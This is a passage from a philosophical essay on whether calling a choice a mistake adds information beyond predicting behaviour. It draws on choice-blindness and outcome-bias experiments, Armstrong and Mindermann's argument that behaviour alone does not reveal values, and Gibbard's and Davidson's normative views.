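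The clearest support for the fitting claim comes from a participant who chose a blonde woman, believes he chose a dark-haired one, and explains the choice by his liking for dark hair. That liking cannot have led him to choose the blonde woman. He credits himself with it because it matches what he believes he did.

Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite or too unsure to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment ruled this out. In later studies, people's scores for compliance and for wanting to make a good impression did not explain who missed the swaps. But in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues report evidence from pupil responses and behaviour that people detect swaps covertly. If so, the 13% figure understates how often people registered that something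 was wrong, and some of the explanations may be less sincere than they sound.

Because explanations of real and swapped choices are so alike, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent most of their reasons. The similarity alone doesn't support this, since true and false testimony often sound alike. The choices, which were between strangers' faces, were also unimportant, and some evidence suggests that people who are more confident of a choice are more likely to notice a switch.

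The most extreme cases involve patients whose surgeons had cut the nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients two pictures at once. A picture of a chicken's claw went to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a picture of a snowy scene went to the right half. He then chose related pictures from a set, pointing to a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and to a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

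Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain, which makes sense of the person's behaviour whatever its source. The patient almost certainly came up with the reason after acting, because the speaking half of the brain had no access to the snow. That lack of access also makes the case a poor guide to how often people with intact brains make up their reasons. It matters for the objection that the patient, the shoppers and nearly all the people holding the wrong photograph described their choices as sensible, and explained them by reasons and wants rather than errors.

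### Judging other people's decisions by their results

A different line of research examines how people judge others. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that caused chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

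Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be good evidence about a decision when the person judging does not know what the decision-maker knew. They tried to rule this out by giving the students all the relevant information that the physician had. They also asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still depended on it.

Another of their experiments pitted the outcome against the quality of the reasoning. Participants imagined a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the student tried the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds, but not after a red one. Even so, when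 the student had won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing. When the student had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read about only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The outcome therefore affected their judgements, but participants who read that the operation had failed still thought, on average, that the decision to operate was correct, so they must have been using something besides the result.

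Outcome bias shows that a verdict can depend on events the chooser could not have foreseen, but this is a different weakness from the one the fitting claim describes. The physician operates in both versions of the story, so a difference in behaviour cannot explain the difference in ratings. The participants also did not have to find a desire to match the behaviour, because they knew from the story that the man was in pain and wanted to keep working.

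Baron and Hershey checked whether knowing the result changed how desirable participants thought the outcomes were. For example, they asked how good ten more years with pain would be, on a scale from 0 for death in surgery to 100 for a successful operation. When a physician had made the decision, participants' answers shifted in the direction that would justify their verdicts. Answers did not shift reliably when the patient had decided, when the decision was about a diagnostic test, or in either of two comparisons involving gambles. One comparison out of five therefore gives a little evidence that people adjust values to suit a verdict.

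The replication also makes it less clear than it was in 1988 that people who judge decisions by their outcomes are violating their own standards. Only 44 of the 705 people who completed it said that the outcome should not count, and many of the others may have taken "correct" to mean that the decision turned out well. But even those 44 gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96), so different standards do not explain the whole effect.

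### Explanations that change what people do next

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman argues that the reasons people invent for their actions afterwards have a use. On his theory, a person who has acted works out which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and then adopts them. His simplest example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid falling. By treating the action as if it had come from that belief and desire, the infant can acquire both, which are useful to have.

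Cushman proposes that instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information that people cannot reason with directly. Natural selection, for instance, has given people a reflex to avoid dangerous heights. Rationalisation turns this information into beliefs and desires that a person can apply in new situations. He calls rationalisation a useful fiction because these beliefs and desires did not cause the original action. The inference resembles the inverse planning that people use to work out somebody else's goal, except that rationalisation creates a goal where there was none.

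Cushman recognises that the procedure would do harm if it were applied to plain errors. Suppose someone wants cookies and believes they are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room by mistake. Concluding that he never wanted cookies, or that they are in the living room after all, would add a second error to the first. Cushman answers that, besides sound reasoning and error, much behaviour comes from processes that are usually beneficial but involve no reasoning.

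That answer makes his theory hard to use in support of the objection. If the dieter inferred her desires from every slice of cake she ate, she would end up with the greedy decomposition, in which she wants whatever she does and never makes a mistake. But dieters often say that they slipped. Rationalisation in Cushman's sense can explain why people sometimes attribute new desires to themselves, but to judge that they made a mistake, they must keep a desire that their behaviour contradicts.

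Several commentaries published with the article disputed how common rationalisation is and what it is for. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer, in *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive* (2020), argued that people usually act on reasons. Jake Quilty-Dunn, in *Rationalization is irrational and self-serving, but useful* (2020), held that the function of rationalisation is to protect people's view of themselves as competent and moral, which keeps them motivated. If he is right, the desires people invent will tend to be flattering, and a worse guide to what is worth wanting than Cushman supposes. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka, in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* (2020), suggested that rationalisation makes people more predictable, and so more attractive partners in cooperation. That would work only if people then acted as their explanations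 implied.

Experiments can test whether people adopt the wants they invent, but the traditional method has a flaw. Experimenters ask people to rate a toaster and a radio, let them choose one, and ask for new ratings. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the other's falls. But ratings are imprecise, and someone who rates the two equally may have liked the toaster slightly more from the start. The choice reflects that preference, and the second rating may too, so the gap can widen even if nobody's preferences have changed. Cushman cites an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues that avoids the problem by tricking people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People came to prefer whichever place they believed they had chosen.

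Choice blindness experiments offer a similar test, because the experimenter decides which option people think they picked. In *Choice blindness and preference change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose a second time between the same faces. When the experimenter had swapped the faces after the first choice, participants more often chose the face they had originally rejected. In *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), Vogel, Hall and colleagues found that participants confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through an incorrect action, and this too altered their later preferences.

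These results do not separate the effect of explaining a choice from the effect of merely believing that one made it. *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to separating them. The experimenters secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues. They asked one group only to confirm the altered answers, and another group to give arguments for them as well. A week later, both groups' attitudes had moved towards the false answers, but the group that had given arguments had moved considerably more. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

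An explanation can therefore be wrong about the choice it was meant to explain and still affect later ones. Someone who has talked himself into liking dark hair may act on that preference next time. If he does, an observer who took his explanation into account would predict his choice better than one who dismissed it as an empty label. The evidence for this is limited to people's explanations of their own choices. An observer's opinion that the dieter slipped has no such effect on her unless she hears it.

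### Whether people find mistakes in the same way

Experiments on choice blindness show beyond reasonable doubt that people sometimes fit wants and reasons to behaviour after the event. How often they do this outside the laboratory is unknown. Psychologists designed most experiments in this area to mislead people or to find influences that people would overlook, so the error rates do not carry over to ordinary explanations, such as a woman's account of why she left her job.

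None of these experiments shows that people usually fit their judgements of error to behaviour. Participants who explained their own choices hardly ever said that they had chosen wrongly. Even after a swap, only 5% of explanations included any reflection on the participant's own choice, typically a question about their motives. Baron and Hershey's participants judged other people's decisions, but the experimenters had told them beforehand what was at stake.

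Many everyday judgements of rationality start from a want that was already known, as when an employee has said he means to be punctual. When a dieter breaks her diet at an office party and her colleagues say she slipped, they assume she still cares about her weight and treat her behaviour as a failure to act on that. If they were fitting her wants to her behaviour, they would decide that she no longer cared about her weight.

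## Whether an account of wants and errors adds information to a prediction

The redundancy claim holds that a verdict on a person's rationality contains nothing beyond the prediction of their behaviour. This claim would need its own test even if people always chose wants and errors to fit behaviour they already knew about. It cannot be quite right if two accounts of a person lead to the same predictions but opposite verdicts.

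### A bowl of crisps

A bowl of crisps gives Martin 6 units of pleasure while he eats it and does 8 units of harm to his health later. He gives future pleasure and harm half the weight of present ones. When a bowl is in front of him, eating it is worth 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, so he eats. When a friend asks a week ahead whether to order him a bowl, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so the bowl is worth 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 and he declines.

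That description already attributes a want and an error to Martin. Someone who saw only his behaviour would know that he eats crisps when they are in front of him and turns them down in advance. At least two accounts fit that behaviour.

On the impatience account, Martin wants the best total without any halving, which makes a bowl worth 6 − 8 = −2. The halving is a flaw in his planner, so eating is a mistake that leaves him 2 worse off. On the full-rationality account, his planner has no flaw and he always takes the highest reward on offer. His reward function assigns 2 to eating on the spot, −1 to eating by advance order and 0 to going without. This could be true, since some people do enjoy a treat more when it is unplanned.

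| | Impatience account | Full-rationality account |
|---|---|---|
| Value of eating on the spot | −2 | 2 |
| Value of eating by advance order | −2 | −1 |
| How he chooses | Halves whatever comes later | Takes the highest reward |
| With a bowl in front of him | Eats | Eats |
| Asked a week ahead | Declines | Declines |
| Is eating on the spot a mistake? | Yes, it costs him 2 | No |
| What a helpful host does | Keeps the bowl away from him | Puts the bowl beside him |

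The difference matters to a host, because putting a bowl beside Martin leaves him 2 worse off if the impatience account is right and 2 better off if the other is. Another possibility is that crisps are good for him on balance, and his mistake is to refuse them in advance because he exaggerates the harm.

With impatience of this kind, an observer can know exactly how a person chooses and still be unsure whether they choose well. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone considering a gym membership. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefits of exercise 30, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t). At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home now looks better.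 A resolute person sticks to the original plan. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never join. All three discount the future in the same way, and it is unclear which of them chooses best.

Skalse and Abate then suppose that an observer knows how such a person discounts, which of the three types the person belongs to and how noisy the choices are. They prove that for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy for someone who discounts at a constant rate. The result holds in nearly every environment in which every episode ends, unless the two ways of discounting agree over the first step. Unlimited observation in that environment doesn't help, though observation in other environments might, since the theorem deals with one at a time. This observer also starts with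 the right planner, which nobody watching Martin has.

### What the labelling rule contributes

Calling Martin's snack a mistake requires some rule for labelling his behaviour. If b is his behaviour, f the rule and v the verdict, then v = f(b). Anyone who knows b and f can work out v, so they learn nothing from being told it. In the notation of information theory, H(v | b, f) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The objector is right on this point. Similarly, the total on a restaurant bill adds no information for a diner who knows the prices and can add them up.

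But Martin's behaviour does not determine which rule a judge uses. One judge may count a choice as a mistake if the person would have turned it down a week earlier, while another may hold that people want whatever they take when it is in front of them. These judges can know the same things about Martin and still disagree about the crisps. A listener who knows all his behaviour and thinks the two rules equally likely has one bit of uncertainty about the verdict, H(v | b) = 1. Hearing the verdict removes that uncertainty, so the redundancy claim, read strictly, is false.

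The objector can fairly argue that the extra bit is about the judge, since the listener has learned which rule the judge uses and nothing new about Martin. Armstrong and Mindermann provide some support for this reading. They write that a decomposition of a known policy would give additional information about whoever produced the decomposition, including their culture, their personality and even how someone had phrased the question to them. They offer this as evidence that sensible decompositions are complicated, but an objector could also cite it.

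The objector can also answer that the rule may be trivially simple, such as "side with the earlier choice". If everyone judges this way, an engineer with a perfect predictor of behaviour need only add one line to it, and it would be an exaggeration to say that the predictor lacked something important.

The length of a rule reflects how hard it is to write down, and has little to do with how much depends on it. "Side with the later choice" is also five words long, and a host who follows it will do the opposite.

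People's rule is also probably not that short. In the discussion under *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a brief post restating his case, Armstrong points out that one complete explanation of human behaviour, that people are always fully rational and always do what they want, is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. Someone who chose a labelling rule for its brevity would therefore end up with one that never labels anything a mistake. If we always side with the earlier choice, we do find mistakes, but not always the ones people recognise. A man may resolve a week before his sister's wedding not to dance, then dance until two in the morning. Few guests would call that a lapse. Adding exceptions for weddings and similar cases would make the rule longer.

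Armstrong thinks the rule feels simple because people apply it mostly through their understanding of other minds, which they cannot switch off and do not notice using. Writing that understanding as computer code would be hard. In the post he suggests that an AI system with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a pointer to a collection of psychology research and an instruction to treat it as roughly true, which is short only because the psychology is in the research. When a reader asked whether this would yield the right assumptions, he said no, though he expected it to come closer than other approaches.

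### More information and more complexity

Armstrong argues in his post that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour, and even more than the full policy. Anyone trying to infer the biases and preferences must therefore get the missing information from normative assumptions.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, the extra information is how far a person's choice falls short of the best one in every situation, which can be calculated from a decomposition. On the impatience account, Martin falls short by 2 when he eats the bowl in front of him and by 0 when he declines one in advance. For a real person, the list of these shortfalls would be enormous. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.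 A sensible account has to specify how far off each of these offers was, while treating a higher offer for better chocolate as no error. On a degenerate decomposition, such as the one on which people want whatever they do, every shortfall is the same number.

Armstrong compares the two kinds of decomposition to compressed files. One file contains a picture, and the other contains the same picture plus a second, intricate one. If the second picture is even partly independent of the first, the file that holds both must be larger.

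A critic of the paper replied that more information need not mean more complexity. The shortest program that produces an object usually contains something that the object lacks. For example, the phrase "twenty nines" is shorter than a row of twenty nines, but it contains the spelling of "twenty", which the row does not. Similarly, the shortest way to produce a table of a harbour's tides over a century may be a model of the sun and moon. The model includes the moon's position at noon on any day, which the table does not list, yet it takes up far less space.

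The sensible account of a person might be like the model of the tides. The greedy decomposition has the person's policy written into its reward function, so its length depends on how briefly the policy can be written. Suppose the shortest way to write the policy is to state what the person really wants and how they really plan, and then run the two together. The greedy decomposition would then contain the sensible account plus some extra code, so a search that started from the shortest programs would reach the sensible account first.

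Armstrong answered that either there is a simple way to get the list of errors from the policy or the sensible account is more complicated than the policy. He allowed that a simple way might exist, but took the long failure to find one as evidence that none does. The critic thought this assumed the point at issue, and seems to be right about the logic. People have also failed to find the shortest program for human behaviour, so their failure to read errors off that program is weak evidence about what it contains.

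Another participant in the discussion argued that if N decompositions are about as complex as the right one, the probability that the right one is the simplest is about 1/N. The critic replied that an alternative made by adding a twist to the right account will always be a little longer than that account. This reply works against twists such as reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function, but not against alternatives that someone could write without starting from the right account.

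People seem to use simplicity when they judge one another. The critic's example is a man who says he cares about the poor but gives little, conspicuously, and to ineffective causes. We could still believe him by finding a separate excuse for each of these facts, but it is much simpler to suppose that he wants his friends to think he cares, and many people would conclude that. But the critic also suspected that simplicity would not be enough, because the simplest description of a brain probably has many parts rather than two. People would then have to argue about which parts an AI should respect and which it should try to improve on.

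The redundancy claim doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. Armstrong noted that if n programs generate the policy, and none is longer than the program for the sensible account, picking out the sensible one takes log₂ n further bits. Two candidates require one bit and a million require about 20. Even if the sensible account turned out to be the shortest, someone would still have to adopt the rule "believe the shortest account", which is itself a labelling rule.

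### The comparison with physical laws

The critic also objected that the argument would imply that physicists cannot discover laws of nature either. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L its laws and E everything that ever happens, so that L(C) = E. There are degenerate pairs here too: C could be an empty void and L the law that E happens, or C could be the whole of E and L a law that does nothing. Both pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest correct pair, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

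Armstrong answered that physicists have a different aim, which is to predict what happens, including what would happen in experiments that nobody runs. With unlimited data and reasoning power, they would succeed. With the same resources, someone who wanted to know Martin's preferences would know his whole policy but still have a decision to make. Another reader expressed the difference in symbols: the physicist wants to find E in L(C) = E, while the person who wants to help needs to find R in p(R) = π.

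Reversed signs are harmless in physics because a theory with two minus signs that cancel gives the right answers as long as people use the whole theory. But a helper takes the reward function R out of its decomposition and pursues it by better means than the person's own planner p, so a minus sign in R no longer cancels with one in p.

As the critic pointed out, physicists sometimes need the laws and the conditions separately. For example, to work out whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet, one normally changes the conditions and applies the same laws. The degenerate law that E happens gives the same result under any conditions, so it implies that posting the codes would have been safe.

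The participant who had argued from chance accepted this. Answering counterfactual questions requires a decomposition of people or of the universe, though prediction does not, and simplicity and accuracy alone would probably not yield a decomposition that answers them. If they did in physics, the participant thought, it would be because the universe really runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever state it starts in. The participant would be astonished to learn that humans have a reward in their heads that they try to maximise and that drives what they do.

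Laws of nature and planners also differ in the evidence available for them. A law of nature applies at every moment, so each pair of successive events is another example of what the law does with a new input. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy. Martin gives us only one example, his own policy, and nobody sees the reward function behind it. Testing his planner the way physicists test a law would require giving him other wants and watching what he did. Studying people who want other things helps only if they share his planner, which is itself an assumption about planners.

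A helper most needs to know what Martin would do if he had the same wants but no flaws. On the impatience account he would leave the crisps alone, and on the full-rationality account he would eat them. His policy specifies what he would do in every situation he might be in, but not what he would do with a different planner. Suppose a drug stopped him from eating crisps. His policy would include his behaviour under the drug, but people could still disagree about whether it had cured his impatience or changed what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar case in which an AI system changes how a person acts. The new behaviour fits both a rational person with new wants and a person with the old wants whom the system has forced to act against them.

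### Complete and incomplete records

Nobody has a complete record of anyone's behaviour, so an account of wants and errors can help predict what the record doesn't cover. The redundancy claim leaves out this use. For example, the impatience and full-rationality accounts both fit everything Martin has done so far, but they lead to different predictions if a friend offers him, a week ahead, a free time lock for his snack cupboard. On the impatience account, he accepts because the lock would prevent something he currently values at −1. On the full-rationality account as it stands, he refuses because the lock would deprive him of a treat worth 2.

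If he accepts, a defender of his rationality can add a reward of 3 for fitting locks. The amended account fits again but begins to look contrived, whereas the impatience account predicted his choice without amendment. With limited data, this is a good reason to prefer the impatience account as a predictor, but a poor one to accept its verdict on his rationality, because the same account with both signs reversed would have predicted the lock equally well. Checking predictions only eliminates accounts that lead to wrong ones, so it cannot settle which of two accounts is correct when both lead to the same predictions.

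Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies at the end of this process, when the record includes Martin's response to every lock, bribe and drug, and every surviving account has been amended to fit the record.

More data of the same kind may not help even before that point. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a proof for the comparisons that engineers often use to train AI systems, in which people say which of two options they prefer. The model behind it has three ingredients: how much better one option is than the other, how much attention people pay to that difference, and a default pull towards one option. With ℓ for the log-odds that people pick option i over option j, v for the options' values, β for attention and η for the default, the equation is

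η = ℓ − β(vᵢ − vⱼ).

Whatever values one assumes, the equation gives a default pull that makes them fit the choices. Suppose people choose crisps over fruit three times out of four, so that ℓ is about 1.1. If fruit is really better by 2 and attention is 1, a default pull of 3.1 towards crisps explains the choices exactly. A larger neural network or more comparisons of the same sort would not remove this freedom to assume any values, and neither would a Bayesian prior by itself.

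*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof of the limits of relying only on a person's record. If two worlds produce identical records of a person but different actions are best in each, any procedure that relies only on the record must behave the same way in both. If it picks the right action for one world with probability 0.7, it can pick the right action for the other with probability at most 0.3. So in at least one of the worlds it is wrong at least half the time, however long the record. Martin's host is in this position if his only evidence is the two choices.

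The same work lists three ways around the problem: interventions, reliable statements of preference, and justified limits on which worlds are possible. The lock is an intervention. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports that intervention can identify biases that depend on what a user believes, such as confirmation bias, when passive observation of the user's actions cannot. That result assumes that the user revises beliefs by Bayes' rule and a bias then distorts them, so the modellers have limited the possible accounts in advance. Without such limits, responses to interventions are just more behaviour to interpret. Statements of preference raise the same difficulty, because someone has to decide that they are reliable.

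Economists have long worked with limits of this sort. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour alone does not determine what people want, what they believe and how they discount the future, so researchers assume one of these to infer another. For example, they may assume that a serving player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, and then infer what the player believes about the chances of each serve. Some predictions about changed circumstances are the same under every account that fits the data, but conclusions about people's welfare can depend heavily on the researcher's assumption, as they do for Martin.

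### Files, minds and redescriptions

A reader of one of Armstrong's posts compared values to the files on a computer. Someone who could simulate every particle in the machine could predict everything it did without mentioning files. For anyone else, thinking in terms of files and folders is a convenient way to make rough predictions. The reader claimed that one could adapt the proof that behaviour doesn't reveal values to prove that computers have no files. To avoid that conclusion, one has to adopt an informal rule, such as that the files are whatever appears when somebody clicks on the file viewer. The corresponding rule for values is that what people do serves their values better than most of the alternatives would have.

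Armstrong liked the comparison but advised against relying on it too much. It shows that a thing can be absent from a complete physical prediction without being a fiction. But identifying that thing requires a labelling rule, and computers have an agreed one because engineers designed the filing system. If every bit on a disk were stored reversed and the reader reversed it back, the screen would look the same, but a technician who copied the disk without the reader would get the opposite of every bit. The technician can look up how a computer's reader works, but no such documentation exists for Martin.

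Philosophers of economics have a related dispute about whether preferences are real mental states or only redescriptions of choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that they are real, and that the evidence for a theory is different from what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, and the small one when the large apple has gone. He may be following a rule of politeness or have complicated preferences about apples in company. They think one explanation can be correct even if his choices fit both, and that his own report might help to show which. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the view that the preferences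 in decision theory only redescribe choices. To be consistent, such preferences must concern very specific options, such as coffee on a morning when one isn't late and there is enough left for a flatmate. She doubts that people have attitudes so detailed, and sees an advantage in a theory that covers habit, impulse and duty without specifying what causes a choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom she criticises, takes a preference to be a judgement of which option is better, all things considered. A defender of his view can answer that the detail is an idealisation that hypothetical choices need just as much. Thoma's position helps the objector less than one might expect, because she accepts that people have broader desires, such as a desire for coffee, and that patterns of choice are evidence of them.

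If wants are real mental states, a labelling rule can use more than behaviour. The verdict on Martin might depend partly on whether he thinks about his health and dismisses the thought as he reaches for the bowl, or never thinks about it. Two men with the same policy could differ in this, so a verdict that depended on it would carry information about Martin himself. A judge would still have to decide which events in Martin's head count as wanting something, which is hard when nothing in the brain has a label, as Alice's poker game showed.

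## The reply that calling a choice a mistake says what the person should have done

The objector's fallback is that verdicts describe people only in the way constellations describe stars. But someone who calls a choice a mistake may not be describing anything. A woman who says her brother made a mistake in lending his car to a neighbour means he shouldn't have lent it.

This reply to the redundancy claim can be tested by imagining two judges who predict exactly the same behaviour from a person in every possible situation. If they can still disagree about whether one of the person's choices was a mistake, as two judges might about Martin's crisps, then calling a choice a mistake is different from predicting behaviour.

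Passing the test doesn't prove much by itself, because two people who agree about everything a cat will do may still disagree about whether it is a nice cat. The reply works only if the judges also disagree about what the person should have done, and aren't just using a word in two different ways.

### Three sales of chocolates

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three sales of chocolates. In each, one detail changes and the price people will pay changes with it. In the first, the social security number experiment, buyers look at the last two digits of their number, say whether they would pay that amount, and then name the price they would really pay. Psychologists call the digits' effect on that price anchoring. In the second sale, the seller either has ordinary manners or is very rude. In the third, the chocolates are either delicious or disgusting.

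Armstrong did not run the sales that vary the seller's manners and the chocolates' taste, but he is confident that people would pay less to the rude seller and less for the disgusting chocolates. In *Normative assumptions* he adds a version in which the seller insults or compliments the buyer and the exchange, including the price, is broadcast to the world. The verdicts in the table are the ones he gives or expects others to give.

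| What differs between the sales | Who pays more | Is the difference in price a bias? |
|---|---|---|
| A number the buyer has just considered | Buyers with a high number | Yes, almost everyone agrees |
| The seller's manners | Buyers with the politer seller | Debatable |
| The seller's manners, with the world watching | Buyers who received compliments | No |
| The taste of the chocolates | Buyers of the delicious ones | No, almost everyone agrees |

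A shopkeeper with good records could forecast all of these differences equally well, and the forecasts would not show which of them were biases.

The sale with the rude seller is the natural place to apply the test, because people might disagree about it. Suppose Ruth and Colin agree about everything a customer will do, including that she will offer £10 for a box of chocolates from a polite seller and £7 for the same box from a rude one. Ruth thinks the lower offer is a mistake, since the chocolates are identical. Colin thinks people are right to pay less to someone who insults them. If each were shopping for the customer and the rude seller asked £8, Ruth would buy the box and Colin would not.

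Armstrong has never heard anybody argue that people value paying prices close to numbers they have recently heard, but someone could hold that view. A reader of *Normative assumptions* made a similar point about money pumps, which are series of trades that a person accepts one by one and that leave them with the same goods and less money. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to show that a pattern of choice is irrational, but the reader pointed out that someone who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment. Likewise, a buyer who loved anchoring might happily pay extra for it. A judge who believed this of ordinary buyers could predict every price correctly and still deny that anyone had made a mistake. We would dismiss this judge because people don't care about such things, but we couldn't learn that from the prices.

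### What should not matter

Armstrong explains these verdicts by saying that rationality is mostly a theory about what doesn't, or shouldn't, matter. Part of it is logic, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But logic alone is rarely enough to show that someone is inconsistent. Armstrong prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody thinks him inconsistent, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. To find an inconsistency, we have to decide that two situations are the same in every way that should matter.

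Let c(s) be what a person chooses in situation s, and let s ~ t mean that the differences between situations s and t should not affect the choice. A judge finds a mistake when s ~ t but c(s) ≠ c(t). Ruth and Colin agree about c for every situation. They disagree about whether the polite sale ~ the rude sale, and c does not determine which of them is right. The definition of ~ says "should not" rather than "does not" because the random number does change what buyers pay.

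If a buyer offers £8 for chocolates after considering a low number and £20 after a high one, the theory lets us conclude that something has gone wrong, but not which offer was too high or too low, so we still don't know what the chocolates are worth to her. The theory also misses consistent mistakes. If a man makes the same bad investment every year, whatever the circumstances, then by this theory he makes no mistake, because he never treats like cases differently.

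Armstrong also suggests that people get their ideas of what matters from the stories they tell about themselves. In these stories they have a few complex emotions and preferences, such as shame or joy, rather than many small, separate ones. They regard an isolated preference as a quirk that they could lose without becoming a different person. In the anchoring experiment, the room is calm, nobody has insulted the buyer, and the number has nothing to do with anything she cares about. Since the stories contain no preference that could explain the price, people call the number's effect on it a bias. The same change in price looks sensible when an insult engages her feelings or a broadcast puts her reputation at stake. Armstrong admits that this account is vague, that the stories are inconsistent, and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

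### Whether preferences are facts

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong contrasts Dennett's intentional stance, which is for prediction, with a preference stance, which people take to find out what someone wants so that they can satisfy it. Both involve separating what a person wants from how they pursue it, but a separation that suits one purpose may not suit the other. For example, treating a buyer as if she wanted to pay prices close to numbers she has heard would give good forecasts, but it would not help a friend choose her birthday present.

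Armstrong concludes that a person's preferences are an interpretation that observers adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. They feel like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in the same way. He compares this to explaining thunder by saying that Thor is angry. That explanation is simple for people who already understand anger, but written out in full it is far more complicated than electromagnetism.

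Armstrong wrote the post to answer a commenter called Veedrac, who was not persuaded. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and thinks that anyone who denies this is wrong about the world. The numbers in a reward function are arbitrary, but so are those on a thermometer. A scale that gave hotter things lower numbers would be about as simple as the usual one, and someone who used it and tried to heat things by raising the number would cool them instead. Yet nobody concludes from this that heat is a matter of interpretation. Veedrac also remarked that Thor becomes the reasonable explanation for lightning once people see him in the sky throwing it.

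Armstrong replied that an outside observer with no human instincts would not find any specific set of preferences in us. But he thinks it is enough that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can define by empathy and self-reflection. Veedrac answered that a superintelligent observer who fully understood conscious experience would surely recognise that people like some things more than others, because liking is a real emotional state.

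Veedrac is persuasive about agony. We can tell hot from cold without a thermometer, by watching ice melt, and perhaps the feeling of agony similarly settles which end of the scale is bad. If so, verdicts can depend on facts about a person that a record of behaviour leaves out, and the comparison with constellations fails even if we don't appeal to norms. But feelings won't settle every verdict. The customer's irritation with the rude seller is as real as her pleasure in the chocolates, and Ruth and Colin could know all her feelings and still disagree about whether the irritation should take £3 off the price.

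### Norms in verdicts and in descriptions

The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a version of the reply in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). On his view, to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. Colin is expressing his acceptance of such norms rather than reporting it, much as someone who says that it's raining expresses a belief about the weather without mentioning beliefs.

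Gibbard represents what a person thinks with pairs (w, n), where w is a complete way the world might be and n is a complete system of norms. A purely factual belief rules out some worlds, while a verdict rules out combinations of worlds and norms. For example, "she was wrong to offer less" excludes every pair in which n permits what she did in w. Ruth and Colin agree about w, including everything the customer will ever do, and differ only about n. Their disagreement is still real, because they could not both have their way if they had to decide together what to do about the £8 box.

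This account supports the reply, but it also grants the objector's point that a listener who already knows all the facts learns nothing new about the customer from Ruth's verdict. For that listener, the verdict only adds something about how to act. People who don't know all the facts can learn some of them from a verdict if they share the speaker's norms. If Ruth tells her husband, who judges as she does, that another customer was right to pay less, he can infer that the chocolates were worse.

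Donald Davidson, another philosopher, thought that norms come in earlier, when one person attributes beliefs and desires to another. As Oaksford (2014) summarises the idea in *Normativity, interpretation, and Bayesian models*, an interpreter observes someone's preferences and looks for beliefs (probabilities) and desires (utilities) that would make those preferences reasonable, while also working out what the person's words mean. The interpreter can do this only by assuming that the person reasons by roughly the interpreter's own standards. Davidson called this the principle of charity, and described it as "finding enough rationality in those we would understand" to make sense of them.

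Suppose a man opens an umbrella as he steps outside. He may believe that it is raining and want to stay dry. Or he may believe that it is raining, want to get soaked, and be hopeless at getting what he wants. Charity is a normative assumption because it excludes the second account, along with other accounts that reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function. If Davidson is right, nobody can neutrally describe a person's beliefs and desires first and evaluate their reasoning later, because the description already relies on a standard of good reasoning. An objector who predicts the man's behaviour from his habits can ignore this, since the prediction attributes no beliefs or desires to him.

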